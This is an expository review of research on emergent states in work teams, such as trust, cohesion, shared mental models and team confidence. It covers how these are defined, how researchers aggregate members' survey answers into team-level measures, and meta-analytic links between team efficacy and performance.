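# Emergent states in teams: confidence, cohesion, shared understanding and trust

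## What emergent states are and which ones have been named

Emergent states are conditions of a team, such as trust, cohesion or confidence, that arise while members work together and then affect how they work next. The term comes from organisational psychology, where Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro (2001), in *A temporally based framework and taxonomy of team processes*, used it to distinguish these conditions from what a team does. For example, going through a checklist together is something surgeons and nurses do, while their trust in one another is a condition of the team that is present even when nobody is speaking. The concept is now standard in research on work teams. It also appears in studies of teams that include both people and an AI system, where it is much less clear what a shared condition would be.

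*Embracing Complexity*, a review of ten years of research on team effectiveness (Mathieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019), uses Kozlowski and Ilgen's seven-part definition of a team: two or more individuals who interact socially, have at least one common goal, come together for tasks that matter to an organisation, depend on one another for workflow and results, hold different roles, and sit inside a larger organisation with boundaries and links to its surroundings. The common goal, the different roles and the mutual dependence matter most. Some authors reserve "team" for groups whose members hold designated positions, such as surgeon and scrub nurse, but Mathieu and colleagues use "team" and "work group" interchangeably.

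### From process to mediator

Research on teams long relied on the input-process-outcome model, which McGrath proposed in 1964. Inputs are the conditions a team starts from, such as its members' skills and personalities, the structure of the task, the leader and the surrounding organisation. Processes are how members interact to get the work done. Outcomes are the results that somebody values, including the quantity and quality of the work and the members' own satisfaction. In the model, inputs affect processes, which in turn affect outcomes. For example, skilled members (input) coordinate well (process), so the operation succeeds (outcome).

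Researchers tended to call anything they could place between inputs and outcomes a process. Marks and colleagues complained that studies had counted cohesion and efficacy as processes, although neither is something a team does. This mislabelling matters in practice because a manager who reads that "process" predicts performance cannot tell whether to teach the team to plan or to find out why its members have so little confidence in it.

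To solve this problem, Marks and colleagues defined the two terms separately. Team processes are "members' interdependent acts" that turn inputs into outcomes, through thinking, talking and doing, in pursuit of a collective goal. Emergent states are "properties of the team that are typically dynamic in nature", and they vary with the team's context, inputs, processes and outcomes. A state may be cognitive (what members know or believe), motivational (what they are willing to put effort into) or affective (what they feel). Marks and colleagues built the framework from earlier taxonomies and reported no new data, so the distinction is a proposed way to sort concepts rather than an empirical finding.

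On this definition, a state belongs to the team and not to any one member, though it is still an open question when several private opinions amount to a single property. A state also changes, as when a team's confidence collapses in an afternoon. A team's average conscientiousness counts as an input instead, because conscientiousness barely shifts from month to month.

Once the middle of the model included states, "process" was too narrow a name for it. *Team Effectiveness 1997-2007* (Mathieu, Maynard and colleagues, 2008) recounts that Ilgen and colleagues renamed the model "input-mediator-outcome" in 2005. A mediator is any process or state through which a team's starting conditions affect its results. Ilgen and colleagues also added a second "input" at the end of the model to show that results feed back into the next round of work.

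*Beyond Separate Emergence*, a paper on the climate for learning in teams, distinguishes states from processes by their inertia. A team's level of trust persists until something changes it, whereas communication affects the team only while somebody is communicating. States and processes still affect each other, because high trust leads to more frequent and more open talk, and open talk may raise trust further. Carter and colleagues (2017) instead sort team properties by how far they show in behaviour, with processes at the more observable end. The two tests mostly agree. An outsider can watch a process, such as one member taking over another's task, but would have to ask the members about a state, such as whether they feel committed to the team.

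Conflict is hard to classify as either a process or a state. Mathieu, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2017), in *A Century of Work Teams in the Journal of Applied Psychology*, concede that interpersonal processes and emergent states overlap almost completely. They make what they call a subtle distinction between what members do to manage a conflict, which is a process, and the level of conflict in the team, which is a state. The inertia test partly supports this distinction, since a grudge can remain after a shouting match ends.

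### Performance episodes

Both definitions assume that teamwork comes in rounds. Marks and colleagues call each round a performance episode, a distinguishable period in which performance accrues and feedback becomes available. Episodes differ greatly in length. In their 2008 review, Mathieu and colleagues contrast sales teams on two-month cycles with others, for instance in aerospace, on two-year cycles. A team often has several episodes running at once, and long episodes divide into shorter ones.

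An episode has two kinds of phase. In a transition phase, the team reviews how it did and plans what to do next through mission analysis, goal specification and strategy formulation. In an action phase, members do the work itself. They monitor progress towards the goal, keep track of resources and surroundings, watch and back up their teammates, and coordinate the order and timing of what they do. Managing conflict, building motivation and confidence, and managing emotions take place in both phases, making ten processes in all. Benda, Kramer and colleagues (2026), in *Process makes perfect*, apply the scheme to teams of scientists and stress that the output of one phase becomes the input for the next. They also point out that some planning happens during action phases, when something unexpected comes up.

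*Complex Problem Solving in Teams* illustrates the phases with simulated firefighting, in which a crew might split up to cover more of the map. The same setting can illustrate the whole model. Suppose a crew of four, with a commander, a spotter and two drivers, must protect a village of twelve houses. Two of them have played before, the wind is strong, and they share one radio channel (inputs). They agree that the village matters more than the forest and decide to send one driver to each side (processes, in a transition phase). When the fire starts, the drivers report their positions, and the commander notices that one of them is overloaded and takes over her radio traffic (processes, in an action phase). After twenty minutes, all four have a similar understanding of who covers what, and they are fairly sure that they will win (a shared mental model and team efficacy, both states). Then the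 wind turns, and the spotter reports it late (a process, done badly). Four houses burn, and the score appears on the screen (outcome).

The crew begins the second exercise by talking over the first. The people and the radio are the same, but the inputs now also include the result of the first exercise and the states it left. The drivers trust the spotter less, and the whole crew has less confidence in its plan. They agree that the spotter will report the wind every two minutes (process). At first the drivers still check the wind themselves, which leaves them less time for the fire (a state shapes a process). The reports arrive on schedule, the drivers stop checking, and their trust recovers (a process changes a state). One house burns in this exercise (outcome).

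In this story, low trust is both a product of the first episode and a starting condition of the second. In their 2019 review, Mathieu and colleagues remark that whether a state counts as an antecedent, a correlate or a consequence depends largely on the study's design, particularly on when the researcher measures it. In their 2008 review, Mathieu and colleagues write that this kind of feedback occurs between episodes, not within them, and that it probably affects states and processes more than who is in the team or how the organisation works. For example, a crew can lose faith in its spotter overnight but need longer to find another one.

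### The 2008 catalogue

The same review listed the six states that had drawn the most attention over the previous decade. Several of them include narrower states.

| State | Definition | Narrower states under the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Team confidence | A shared belief that the team can succeed | Team efficacy (at a particular task); potency (in general, across tasks) |
| Empowerment | A shared belief that the team controls its immediate work and is responsible for how it functions | None |
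| Climate | The norms, attitudes and expectations that members perceive in their setting | Safety, service and justice climates, among others |
| Cohesion | Members' commitment to the team's task or to one another | Interpersonal cohesion, task cohesion, group pride |
| Trust | Willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions without relying on being able to monitor or control them | None |
| Collective cognition | Knowledge or priorities that members share or organise in compatible ways | Shared mental models (of the task or of the team); strategic consensus (managers' agreement on priorities) |

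The entries have different origins. Researchers first used climate to describe whole organisations and only later applied it to teams. Trust began at a smaller scale. The definition, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wrote in 1995, describes one party's attitude to another and does not specify what it means for a team of six to have trust. Mathieu and colleagues limited empowerment to the members' belief that they have authority, leaving out structural empowerment, the actual delegation of authority to a team. Psychological safety, a shared belief that members can ask, disagree or admit mistakes without punishment, has no entry of its own, although the review mentions it as an example of a state, and the "safety climate" in the table is about accidents.

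Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies. They report how closely a state is related to performance as a corrected correlation (ρ), which is the average correlation across the studies, adjusted for measurement error, on a scale from −1 to 1. Gully and colleagues found a ρ of .41 for team efficacy, which means that more confident teams tended to perform better. Confidence accounted for about 17 per cent of the differences in performance (.41 squared), but this correlation does not show that confidence caused the performance.

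### Blends of process and state

Some mediators fit neither heading. Mathieu and colleagues class team learning, behavioural integration and transactive memory as blends. "Team learning" means both the activity of acquiring, sharing, combining and applying knowledge and the knowledge that the team has stored as a result, for instance in written procedures. Behavioural integration, which Hambrick introduced as a concept for top management teams, comprises exchanging information, collaborating and making decisions jointly. A team that does all three is considered to be in a state of integration. A transactive memory system consists of each member's specialised knowledge and the members' awareness of who knows what.

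The inertia test gives different results for team learning, behavioural integration and transactive memory systems. If the whole team goes on holiday for a month, team learning as an activity stops on the first day, but the written procedures and whatever the members remember are still there when they return. "Team learning" therefore names both a process and a state, which a careful study can measure separately. Behavioural integration almost disappears during the holiday. Managers who exchange no information and decide nothing together are not integrated in Hambrick's sense, however well they get on, so "state" in this case means little more than a high level of process. A transactive memory system remains nearly intact because everyone still knows who handles the contracts, so it looks like an ordinary emergent state under the 2008 definition.

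Transactive memory counts as a blend only because of what researchers include in it. In 2019 Mathieu and colleagues divided it into specialisation, which is a matter of composition and structure; coordination, which is a process; and credibility, which is a state. *Definitions of Team Constructs* (2023), a short glossary of the field, also includes the encoding, retrieval and communication of information, which are things people do. If coordination were left out, there would be little reason to call transactive memory a blend. But when it is included, a finding that transactive memory improves performance may partly be a finding that well-coordinated teams do better. The 2001 definitions were meant to remove this confusion.

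### How the list changed

The next revision came in 2017, when Mathieu and colleagues wrote that researchers increasingly saw the input-process-outcome model as a limit on more dynamic theories. They replaced its separate columns and left-to-right arrow with three overlapping circles. The circles represent the team's tasks and structure, its members' characteristics, and its processes and emergent states, all of which change over time and affect one another.

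The 2019 review by Mathieu and colleagues kept the framework but reclassified some of the states within it. Cohesion, trust, potency and climate stayed among the ordinary mediators. The review moved empowerment to the overlap with structure because it involves both how an organisation distributes authority and how members see it. It moved psychological safety, shared cognition and transactive memory to the overlap with composition. The reason is clear for shared mental models, since a team's model consists in how its members' individual models line up. The reason is harder to see for psychological safety, and the review also lists a "psychological safety climate" among the ordinary mediators.

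The circles show how teams work more accurately, but they make the boundary harder to apply. For example, Mathieu and colleagues still describe empowerment in 2019 as an emergent state that arises from roles, work design and the characteristics of members and leaders. But every emergent state arises from inputs by definition, and that does not make it part input. The 2008 treatment was clearer because it separated the delegation of authority from the belief in it.

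In *Team Emergent States*, Rapp, Maynard and colleagues (2021) revisited the original scheme's division of states into cognitive, affective and motivational. They reviewed the literature from 2000 to 2020, focusing on the eight most-researched states, and proposed that a state can be an "amalgam" of two or more of these categories. Amalgams differ from the 2008 blends, which mix a condition with an activity. The new category is useful because some states are hard to place in just one of the original three. *Definitions of Team Constructs*, which takes its category definitions from Rapp and colleagues, classifies both psychological safety and team efficacy as affective, although it defines each as a belief. The 2017 review classifies efficacy as motivational, and either classification is defensible.

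Researchers keep naming new emergent states. *Team Resilience as a Second-Order Emergent State* hypothesizes that resilience results from a team's actions and processes rather than being a process itself, but this still needs validation. *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, a study of teams working with AI, splits the mediator into two steps, processes and then states. This order fits a single pass through an episode but omits the effect of states on later processes, such as the effect of trust on communication. The study measures cognitive diversity as a state, whereas the 2008 review treated diversity as an input.

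Surveys do not separate team processes from emergent states very well. In 2008 Mathieu and colleagues warned that measures of the two typically correlate highly, especially when the same people complete both at the same time. They wondered whether members can make such fine distinctions or simply report a general impression of how well the team is doing. A study that measures only empowerment, and finds that it links good leadership to good results, may therefore have picked up cohesion or planning instead. They favoured measuring different things at different times and from different sources: planning before the action starts, backup behaviour through observers, and cohesion by asking the members. Mathieu and colleagues repeated the warning in 2017.

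## How individual views become a property of the team

Researchers usually measure a team's trust or confidence by giving each member a questionnaire. The answers are individual opinions, so researchers need an argument for treating them as a property of the team. The usual argument is that members form views of their team, working together makes these views converge, and the shared view then affects how members behave. For example, if the members of a firefighting crew have all come to believe in the plan, they will keep to it when the wind turns, so it seems fair to describe the crew itself as confident.

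Individual views can fail to become a property of the team at any step. Members may not have formed a view when the researcher asks. Their views may never match, or may match for reasons unrelated to working together. Even a shared view may have no effect beyond that of the members' separate opinions.

### Composition and compilation

Kozlowski and Klein (2000), in *A multilevel approach to theory and research in organizations*, call a phenomenon emergent when it starts in what individuals think, feel or do, grows through their interaction, and appears at the level of the group. Team size is not emergent in this sense because it does not depend on anybody's opinion. Members can settle a disagreement about team size by counting, but they cannot settle a disagreement about how confident the team is that way.

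Emergence can work by composition or by compilation. In composition, members contribute the same kind of thing in roughly the same amount, as rowers do, and the average describes the team well. In compilation, members contribute different things, as the pitcher, fielders and batters do in baseball, and the team's property depends on the pattern of those contributions. Sometimes one member decides the result, as when the slowest climber sets the party's pace or a single juror hangs a jury. Kozlowski and Klein treat composition and compilation as the ends of a range, with several forms in between.

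The same state can arise in either way. Early researchers of shared mental models assumed that all members hold the same knowledge, while later researchers allowed for different pieces of knowledge that fit together. A researcher who averages the members' answers assumes composition, perhaps without noticing, and will miss the shared understanding in a team whose members know different things that fit together.

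### From "I" to "we"

In *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels*, Chan (1998) distinguished five ways to build a team-level concept from individual scores, using climate as his main example.

| Model | What the team-level property is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum or average of members' scores, however much they differ | Average perception of the workplace |
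| Direct consensus | A view that members share, each speaking for himself or herself | Members agree in how they perceive the workplace |
| Referent-shift consensus | A view that members share about the group | Members agree that the team can do the task |
| Dispersion | How much members' scores differ | Climate strength, the degree to which perceptions match |
| Process | A team process that parallels one inside an individual | Members' views merge into a common one, as one person's separate beliefs merge into a general belief |

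The change of referent matters most for emergent states. When the referent shifts from the individual to the team, the questionnaire item "I am confident that I can perform this task" becomes "I am confident that my team can perform this task". A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. For example, four excellent soloists who have never played together may each be confident in their own playing but doubtful about the quartet. Averaging their self-confidence would then give the quartet a high score for team confidence, even though none of them is confident in it.

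Even with the new wording, each answer is still one person's belief, though now a belief about the group. Chan uses the term "team efficacy" only when members agree in this belief. He also describes a more demanding shift, in which each person reports how the others see things. Members of a crew could all be privately happy with the plan while believing that the others doubt it, and a questionnaire about their own opinions would not reveal that belief.

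In 2000 there was still little evidence that the wording makes a practical difference. Kozlowski and Klein cited studies in which questions about the group produced more agreement within groups or predicted group performance better, but they added that in other cases it made no difference whether the question was about the group. The conceptual reason for asking about the team is stronger, because if the state is supposed to be a view of the team, the question has to be about the team.

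### Measuring agreement

In both of Chan's consensus models, researchers must show that members agree before they average the answers. A common index is r_wg, which compares the disagreement in a team with the disagreement that random answers would produce:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the members' ratings, and σ² is the variance expected if members chose among the answer options at random, with each option equally likely. For A options, σ² = (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 on a five-point scale. r_wg is 1 when members agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones would.

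Suppose a day crew and a night crew, with three members each, rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The day crew answers 4, 4 and 5, and the night crew 5, 5 and 3. Both average 4.33, but the variance is 0.33 in the day crew and 1.33 in the night crew, which gives r_wg values of 0.83 and 0.33. By the usual rule of thumb, which requires about 0.70, a researcher could treat confidence as a property of the day crew but not of the night crew. In teams this small, however, one answer can change r_wg a great deal. If the night crew member who answered 3 had answered 4, that crew would also have reached 0.83.

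The other common index, the intraclass correlation or ICC(1), is a single figure for a whole sample of teams. It is the share of all the variation in ratings that goes with team membership:

ICC(1) = B/(B + W)

B is the variance between the teams' averages, and W is the variance of members' ratings around their own team's average. The day and night crews have the same average, so B and ICC(1) are both zero, even though the day crew's members agree well with each other. A high ICC(1) requires that members resemble their teammates more than they resemble people in other teams.

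The two indices can therefore give different results. If everyone in a company is about equally confident, r_wg will be high in every team while ICC(1) stays near zero. Some researchers hold that agreement within the team is enough to justify an average, but Chan thinks that a lack of differences between teams should make researchers doubt the team-level concept, since the shared view may belong to the whole company. Chan's view seems right for emergent states, which are supposed to come from a team's own work, because if forty teams with different histories all report the same confidence, those histories are unlikely to be the reason.

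### How consensus forms

Observing that a team agrees at one moment is not enough to tell how the agreement arose. Kozlowski and Klein list several forces that make views converge, including conversation, leaders who interpret events for everybody, training of newcomers, and exposure to the same policies. People also tend to join organisations that suit them and leave those that do not, which makes the remaining staff more alike. Interaction among teammates can also make their views diverge, and some of the forces that produce agreement do not require it. For example, five employees who have read the same alarming memo may agree about the company before they meet.

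There is nevertheless good evidence that people converge when they make judgements together. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but when people gave their estimates aloud in a group, the estimates drew closer together. Work groups converge too. *Measuring and Evaluating Convergence Processes Across a Series of Group Discussions* (2018) reports that members' assessments of past discussions converged immediately, whereas their expectations about future work took longer. Members had all witnessed the past discussions but had to guess about the future work. Confidence is also largely a guess about the future, so it may converge more slowly too.

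To study convergence itself, researchers have to follow the same teams over time. ICC(1) is a poor tool for this because it rises either when members move closer to their teammates or when the teams' averages move further apart. Lang, Bliese and de Voogt (2018), in *Modeling consensus emergence in groups using longitudinal multilevel methods*, offered an alternative, the consensus emergence model. The model estimates each team's trend and each member's lasting tendency to rate higher or lower than the team. It then tests whether the variation that remains shrinks or grows from one survey to the next. The standard deviation of this remainder at time t is

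σ_t = σ₀ × exp(δt)

where t is 0 at the first survey, 1 at the second, and so on. A negative δ means growing consensus, and a positive δ means growing disagreement. If σ₀ is 2.60 and δ is −0.06, the standard deviation falls to 2.45 and then to 2.31, or by about 6 per cent each time.

Lang, Bliese and Runge (2019), in *Detecting Consensus Emergence in Organizational Multilevel Data*, show how much the results of the two methods can differ. They constructed ratings for ten groups of five people at three points in time. ICC(1) fell from .11 to .02 and stayed there, as if the little consensus there was had disappeared. The consensus emergence model gave a δ of −0.22, which means that the unexplained variation shrank by about a fifth from each time point to the next. Members' ratings had moved closer to their group's average, but the groups' averages had moved closer to one another even faster,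 which lowered ICC(1).

In data from US Army companies, the method showed that soldiers became more alike in their job satisfaction during a major change in technology. Lang and colleagues stress that this finding concerns similarity, not whether satisfaction rose or fell. It also does not show that the soldiers influenced one another, because those in the same company were going through the same change. Lang and Bliese have since reanalysed Sherif's published data with the same methods, according to an interview with SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists. Social influence is easier to isolate in Sherif's dark room because the light gave people nothing to converge on except one another's estimates.

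The model also has a limitation. Because it sets aside each member's lasting tendency, δ can turn negative when members' opinions become steadier but still differ. Lang and colleagues provide a version of the intraclass correlation, calculated from the model, that counts lasting differences as disagreement. A careful study would report both this correlation and δ. It would also need enough teams, and an early simulation suggested about twenty for a typical design.

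### Agreement before there is anything to agree on

Researchers who ask a new team about its trust assume that the members have an opinion. Carter, Carter and DeChurch (2015) tested this assumption in *Implications of Observability for the Theory and Measurement of Emergent Team Phenomena*. They expected members to be able to rate visible behaviour, such as helping a teammate, almost at once. They expected members to need longer to rate trust and other states, which have to be inferred from what they see.

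Carter and colleagues' method relied on how consistent the answers were with one another. If a member has an opinion about the team's trust, it should drive her answers to all seven questions on trust. If she has none, her answers will be erratic or will reflect something else, such as her mood. The researchers estimated how strongly the answers reflected each member's own perception and a level common to the team. When the first link grew stronger, they called it individual calibration, and when the second did, team calibration. "Accuracy" in their paper therefore means that answers reflect an underlying opinion. No outside observer checked whether the teams were right about themselves.

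For the laboratory study, they assigned 648 undergraduates to 216 three-person teams, each with a leader and two members in support roles. Pairs of teams had to get a convoy of humanitarian supplies through a combat zone in a computer simulation. Each team completed two 40-minute missions, with 10 minutes for planning and 30 for action. Members rated their planning after the first 10 minutes of each mission and everything else at the end of it.

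Ratings of all three states (trust, confidence in what teammates know, and awareness that members have specialised knowledge) showed both individual and team calibration between the missions. None of the four process ratings showed team calibration. Ratings of planning showed individual calibration, perhaps because members had spent only ten minutes together when they first rated it.

Carter and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the difference between states and processes is small. They counted an effect only if it was statistically significant and larger than .10. The team calibration effects for the three states were .11 or .12. The effect for planning was also statistically significant, but at .08 it fell below the cutoff. Carter and colleagues concluded that states and processes lie on a continuum of visibility.

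The second, "quasi-field" study followed student project teams for eight weeks. Each team of three or four took an ecology, social psychology or business course at one of two universities, one in the United States and one in France, and worked with three other teams on a plan to address an environmental problem. The work counted towards their grades. Students filled in questionnaires in weeks 3, 5 and 8. Five doctoral students separately judged how easily a new team could observe what each question was about.

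The harder a property was to observe, the more team calibration it showed between week 3 and week 8 (a correlation of −.77 across six properties). Ratings of team efficacy kept improving throughout. Ratings of whether teammates were competent and dedicated improved mostly between weeks 3 and 5. Ratings of more emotional trust, such as expecting teammates to respond caringly to one's problems, improved slowly. Ratings of coordination and specialisation did not improve, presumably because members could already judge them by week 3. Individual calibration did not appear, and Carter and colleagues suggest it happened before the first survey.

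They also calculated ICC(1) in the ordinary way and again after removing measurement error.

| State | Week 3: ordinary / corrected | Week 5: ordinary / corrected | Week 8: ordinary / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | .15 / .01 | .26 / .04 | .09 / .28 |
| Trust in competence and dedication | .02 / .12 | .08 / .12 | .19 / .21 |
| Team efficacy | .00 / .06 | .27 / .22 | .13 / .19 |
| Confidence in teammates' knowledge | .00 / .07 | .00 / .32 | .00 / .44 |

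Many researchers accept an ICC(1) above .10 as grounds for averaging members' scores. By that standard, the teams shared a level of emotional trust in weeks 3 and 5 but no longer did by week 8. The corrected figures, however, show almost no real agreement until week 8.

Carter and colleagues explain how the early agreement could arise. People who barely know their teammates still have to answer the questionnaire, so they may go by whether the others seem likeable or whether the first meeting was fun. If one team had a fun first meeting and another did not, members' answers will resemble their teammates' answers and ICC(1) will rise, but the agreement will reflect those first impressions rather than trust. Error can also make agreement look lower than it is, when each member misjudges the team in a different direction.

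r_wg has a similar weakness because it assumes that people without an opinion would use the whole scale. Suppose instead that polite strangers never go below 4 and choose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin. The expected variance is 0.25, so their r_wg will average about 0.88, higher than the day crew's, although they have no view of the team at all.

The numbers from the student projects call for some caution. Only 160 students from 76 teams responded, about two per team, and only 111 of them answered in week 5. For confidence in teammates' knowledge in week 8, the correction raises the figure from .00 to .44, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the statistical model. The correlation of −.77 is based on six data points. The laboratory study was much larger and showed the same tendency, with a correlation of −.64 across its seven measures, though this one narrowly missed statistical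 significance. Together, the studies give good reason not to survey a new team once and treat its members' agreement as proof of a shared state.

### Whether the common view does anything

Members may have real opinions that agree without the agreement affecting how they behave. Each of them might work harder simply because he or she is confident. "The team's confidence" would then be a convenient summary, like the average height of a basketball team.

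A correlation between average confidence and team performance cannot settle this. Kozlowski and Klein point out that correlations between group averages tend to be higher than correlations between the same measures in individuals, so we can infer little about what happens in each member from a strong correlation across teams. A better test would compare teams like the day crew and the night crew, which have the same average but differ in agreement. If the crews that agree more do better, agreement matters in its own right. Chan's dispersion model allows this test because it treats the degree of agreement as a variable that may predict performance.

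There is also a plausible mechanism, because members act on what they expect from one another. Kozlowski and Klein describe how repeated exchanges between pairs of people settle into routines for the whole team. A driver who knows that everyone else believes in the plan can stop preparing for them to abandon it, which her own confidence alone would not allow. On this account, the effect depends on members knowing that they agree, which questionnaires about the team seldom measure.

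Timing offers weaker support. Carter and colleagues cite earlier research in which team properties measured later in a team's life had stronger effects on its results. This fits the idea that a view has to form before it can affect results. But members surveyed later also know more about how well the team is doing, which may influence their answers.

### Objections to the measures

One objection is that researchers define emergent states as changeable but study them as if they were fixed. In the dissertation *The Head and the Heart in Crisis*, Saghafian (2018) raises this objection to studies of teams in crises. A single survey cannot show whether a team's mood is rising, falling or about to split. Saghafian instead observed 20 teams of MBA students in a simulated company crisis and coded the emotions they displayed from moment to moment. The better teams kept returning to discussing and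 updating their decisions in a fairly neutral mood, while the weaker teams were drawn to several different combinations of activity and mood.

The objection is a fair criticism of the way much of the literature studies emergent states, but not of the concept itself. The consensus emergence model was designed to track change, and there are now enough longitudinal studies for Fyhn, Schei and Sverdrup (2023) to review in *Taking the emergent in team emergent states seriously*. Observers can follow change far more closely than surveys can, but they record behaviour and have to infer the state from it, which can mislead them when, for example, a frightened surgeon looks calm.

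Coultas, Driskell and colleagues (2014) argue in *A Conceptual Review Of Emergent State Measurement* that ways of measuring emergent states have multiplied and fragmented. As a result, researchers struggle to compare findings about what is supposedly the same state, and practitioners do not know which measure to choose. Coultas and colleagues propose applying the principles of psychological testing more strictly.

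Some of this variety is legitimate. Kozlowski and Klein hold that there is no single best way to measure a team-level concept, since an average suits a shared belief but not a pattern of differences. Researchers who study team efficacy with different wording, referents and rules for averaging should still explain their choices. In 1998, Chan similarly attributed the slow progress of research on group efficacy to a lack of explicit models.

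*Team Emergent States as Emotional Needs* (2025) finds that there is still no consensus on what emergent states are or which elements they include, and proposes reducing them to a core set of human needs. That would shorten the list of states, but needs belong to individuals, so researchers would still have to explain how several people's needs make up one property of a team.

### A team split into two camps

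Suppose the members of two six-person teams rate their team's confidence. The ratings are 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 in the first team and 1, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 in the second. Both teams have a mean of 3 and an r_wg of 0.40, but the first consists of two camps whose members agree perfectly among themselves. A researcher who looked only at the mean and r_wg would conclude that both teams lack consensus to the same degree.

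Chan distinguishes low agreement, where opinions are scattered, from high disagreement, where there are subgroups, each with its own consensus. He advises plotting the answers before calculating anything and checking whether the clusters match a real division, such as departments or shifts. In more extreme cases, r_wg does indicate a problem. Answers of 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 vary more than random ones would and produce an r_wg of −1.4. Researchers often reset negative values to zero, which removes that indication.

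In the split team, the split itself is a property of the team and an example of compilation. Kozlowski and Klein count such patterns as emergent and connect them with conflict and the formation of coalitions. Each camp may have a state of its own, but the team as a whole should not be described as moderately confident, because nobody in it is. To establish whether a given split matters, Chan would want a theory of what it does and evidence that it predicts something.

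Some disagreement arises because members do different jobs. A surgeon and an anaesthetist see different parts of an operation, so they may differ about how well the team works or whether it is safe to speak up. Edmondson (2020), in *Into the Fray*, notes that such differences in expertise make disagreement hard to interpret, and that when a team's membership changes, it is unclear whom to count. It is also unclear whether to count an AI system that does some of the work but doesn't fill in a survey.

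### A team five minutes old

Members of a new team can agree about it before they have worked together, perhaps because they work for the same hospital, have had the same training, or like one another. If they rate their trust at 4 or 5, both r_wg and ICC(1) may be acceptable. But an emergent state has to arise from the team's work, so their agreement is better described as an input, a set of expectations they brought with them.

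Carter and colleagues did not survey anyone this early. They first collected ratings of trust after 40 minutes, and those ratings became more accurate by the end of the next mission. The researchers allow for exceptions, since a sudden and difficult event may show at once whether teammates are competent. For example, a team treating a cardiac arrest may have better grounds for its confidence after five minutes than a committee has after a month of meetings.

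## Team confidence

Team confidence comes in two forms: team efficacy, which is confidence about a particular task, and potency, which is confidence in the team's general ability. Many researchers call team efficacy "collective efficacy".

Neither belief is the same as the members' average confidence in themselves, as with the four soloists who doubted their quartet. The two beliefs can also differ from each other. The doctors and nurses on a night shift may believe that together they can handle almost any case (high potency) but doubt that they could manage a helicopter evacuation, which they have never practised (low team efficacy for that task).

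Questionnaires reflect the difference between potency and team efficacy. Woodley, McLarnon and O'Neill (2019), in *The Emergence of Group Potency and Its Implications for Team Effectiveness*, measured potency by asking engineering students whether they agreed with statements such as "No task is too tough for this team." Goncalo, Polman and Maslach (2010), in *Can Confidence Come Too Soon?*, measured team efficacy by asking undergraduates how certain they were, from 0 to 100, that their group would earn each of nine marks between 75 and 100 per cent on its project.

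According to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025), a technical report on measures for teams of people and AI systems, Collins and Parker (2010) further divided team confidence into confidence in the outcome, such as a grade, and confidence in the process, such as whether members will actively help one another. In their study, confidence in the outcome was the strongest predictor of performance, while confidence in the process was more closely related to how far members created good conditions for teamwork.

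### From confidence to results

Confidence is supposed to improve performance through the goals a team sets, the effort it makes and its persistence after failure. If the members of the firefighting crew believe in the crew, they will aim to save all twelve of the houses they have to protect, whereas a doubtful crew might settle for eight. The harder goal takes more work, and each driver is more willing to do that work if she expects the others to do their jobs well. If the wind then turns and four houses burn, a confident crew is likely to blame the wind and try again, while a doubtful crew may conclude that it isn't good enough and put in less effort.

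Goncalo and colleagues cite research on individuals in which people with high confidence blamed failure on bad luck, while those with low confidence blamed it on a lack of ability. Blaming luck keeps people going, but it gives them no reason to change their method.

Bray (2004), in *Collective Efficacy, Group Goals, and Group Performance of a Muscular Endurance Task*, tested whether goals explain the link between team confidence and performance. Thirty-seven teams of three reported their confidence and goals between two endurance trials. More confident teams did better in the second trial, even when Bray controlled for their first result, and their goals accounted for the link. However, confidence, goals and performance correlated at between .73 and .92, so their effects are hard to separate with only 37 teams.

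### How strong the link is

*A meta-analysis of team-efficacy, potency, and performance* (Gully, Incalcaterra and colleagues, 2002) pooled 67 studies. The corrected correlation with performance was .41 for team efficacy and .37 for potency. For the two kinds of confidence together, it was .39 across teams and .20 across individuals. That gap is weak evidence for a shared state because, as Kozlowski and Klein warned, correlations between group averages tend to be higher than correlations between individuals' scores anyway.

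*Collective Efficacy, Group Potency, and Group Performance* (Stajkovic, Lee and Nyberg, 2009) drew on more data, 96 studies of 6,128 groups, and found somewhat lower correlations with performance, .35 for team efficacy and .29 for potency. Either kind of confidence is therefore associated with roughly a tenth of the variance in performance. Both meta-analyses found that team efficacy was more closely linked to performance when members depended more on one another. Recent work, such as *Do Students' Motivation Influence Interprofessional Competencies?*, a study of students in the health professions, still relies on these two meta-analyses for the size of the link between confidence and performance.

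Team efficacy and potency correlated at .65, and Stajkovic and colleagues concluded that potency affects performance entirely through team efficacy. On this account, a team that thinks well of itself in general becomes more confident about the task in front of it, and this specific confidence affects the work. The three correlations are enough to estimate how well each belief predicts performance when the other is held constant:

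- Team efficacy: (.35 − .65 × .29) / (1 − .65²) ≈ .28
- Potency: (.29 − .65 × .35) / (1 − .65²) ≈ .11

By this rough calculation, team efficacy mediates most of potency's link with performance, though perhaps not all of it. The calculation cannot show which belief comes first. Becoming confident at one task after another may also lead a team to think well of itself in general.

The correlation between team efficacy and performance also depended on how researchers collected the answers. It was .32 when they averaged members' separate ratings and .45 when the team discussed the question and gave a single answer. One possible reason is that members who have discussed their chances know what the others think and can act on it. Another is that the discussion brings out information about the team's ability, which makes the answer a more accurate forecast but doesn't improve the team's performance.

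### Whether confidence only records past success

A team that has won ten matches will be confident, and it will probably win the eleventh because it is good. Its confidence would then predict the result without contributing to it. A survey at a single point in time cannot rule this out. Holding earlier performance constant, as Bray did, helps, as does following teams over time to test both whether confidence predicts later performance and whether performance predicts later confidence.

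De Jong, de Ruyter and Wetzels (2006), in *Linking Employee Confidence to Performance*, followed 51 self-managing teams in financial services. According to Boise State University's *Linking employee confidence to performance*, a summary of the study, the teams worked for one of Europe's largest banks and had about 20 employees each, and the researchers surveyed them and their customers twice over seven months. Team efficacy predicted later revenues and customers' ratings of the service, and both predicted later team efficacy. Potency predicted neither revenues nor ratings, but it rose after good customer ratings, as one would expect from the objection.

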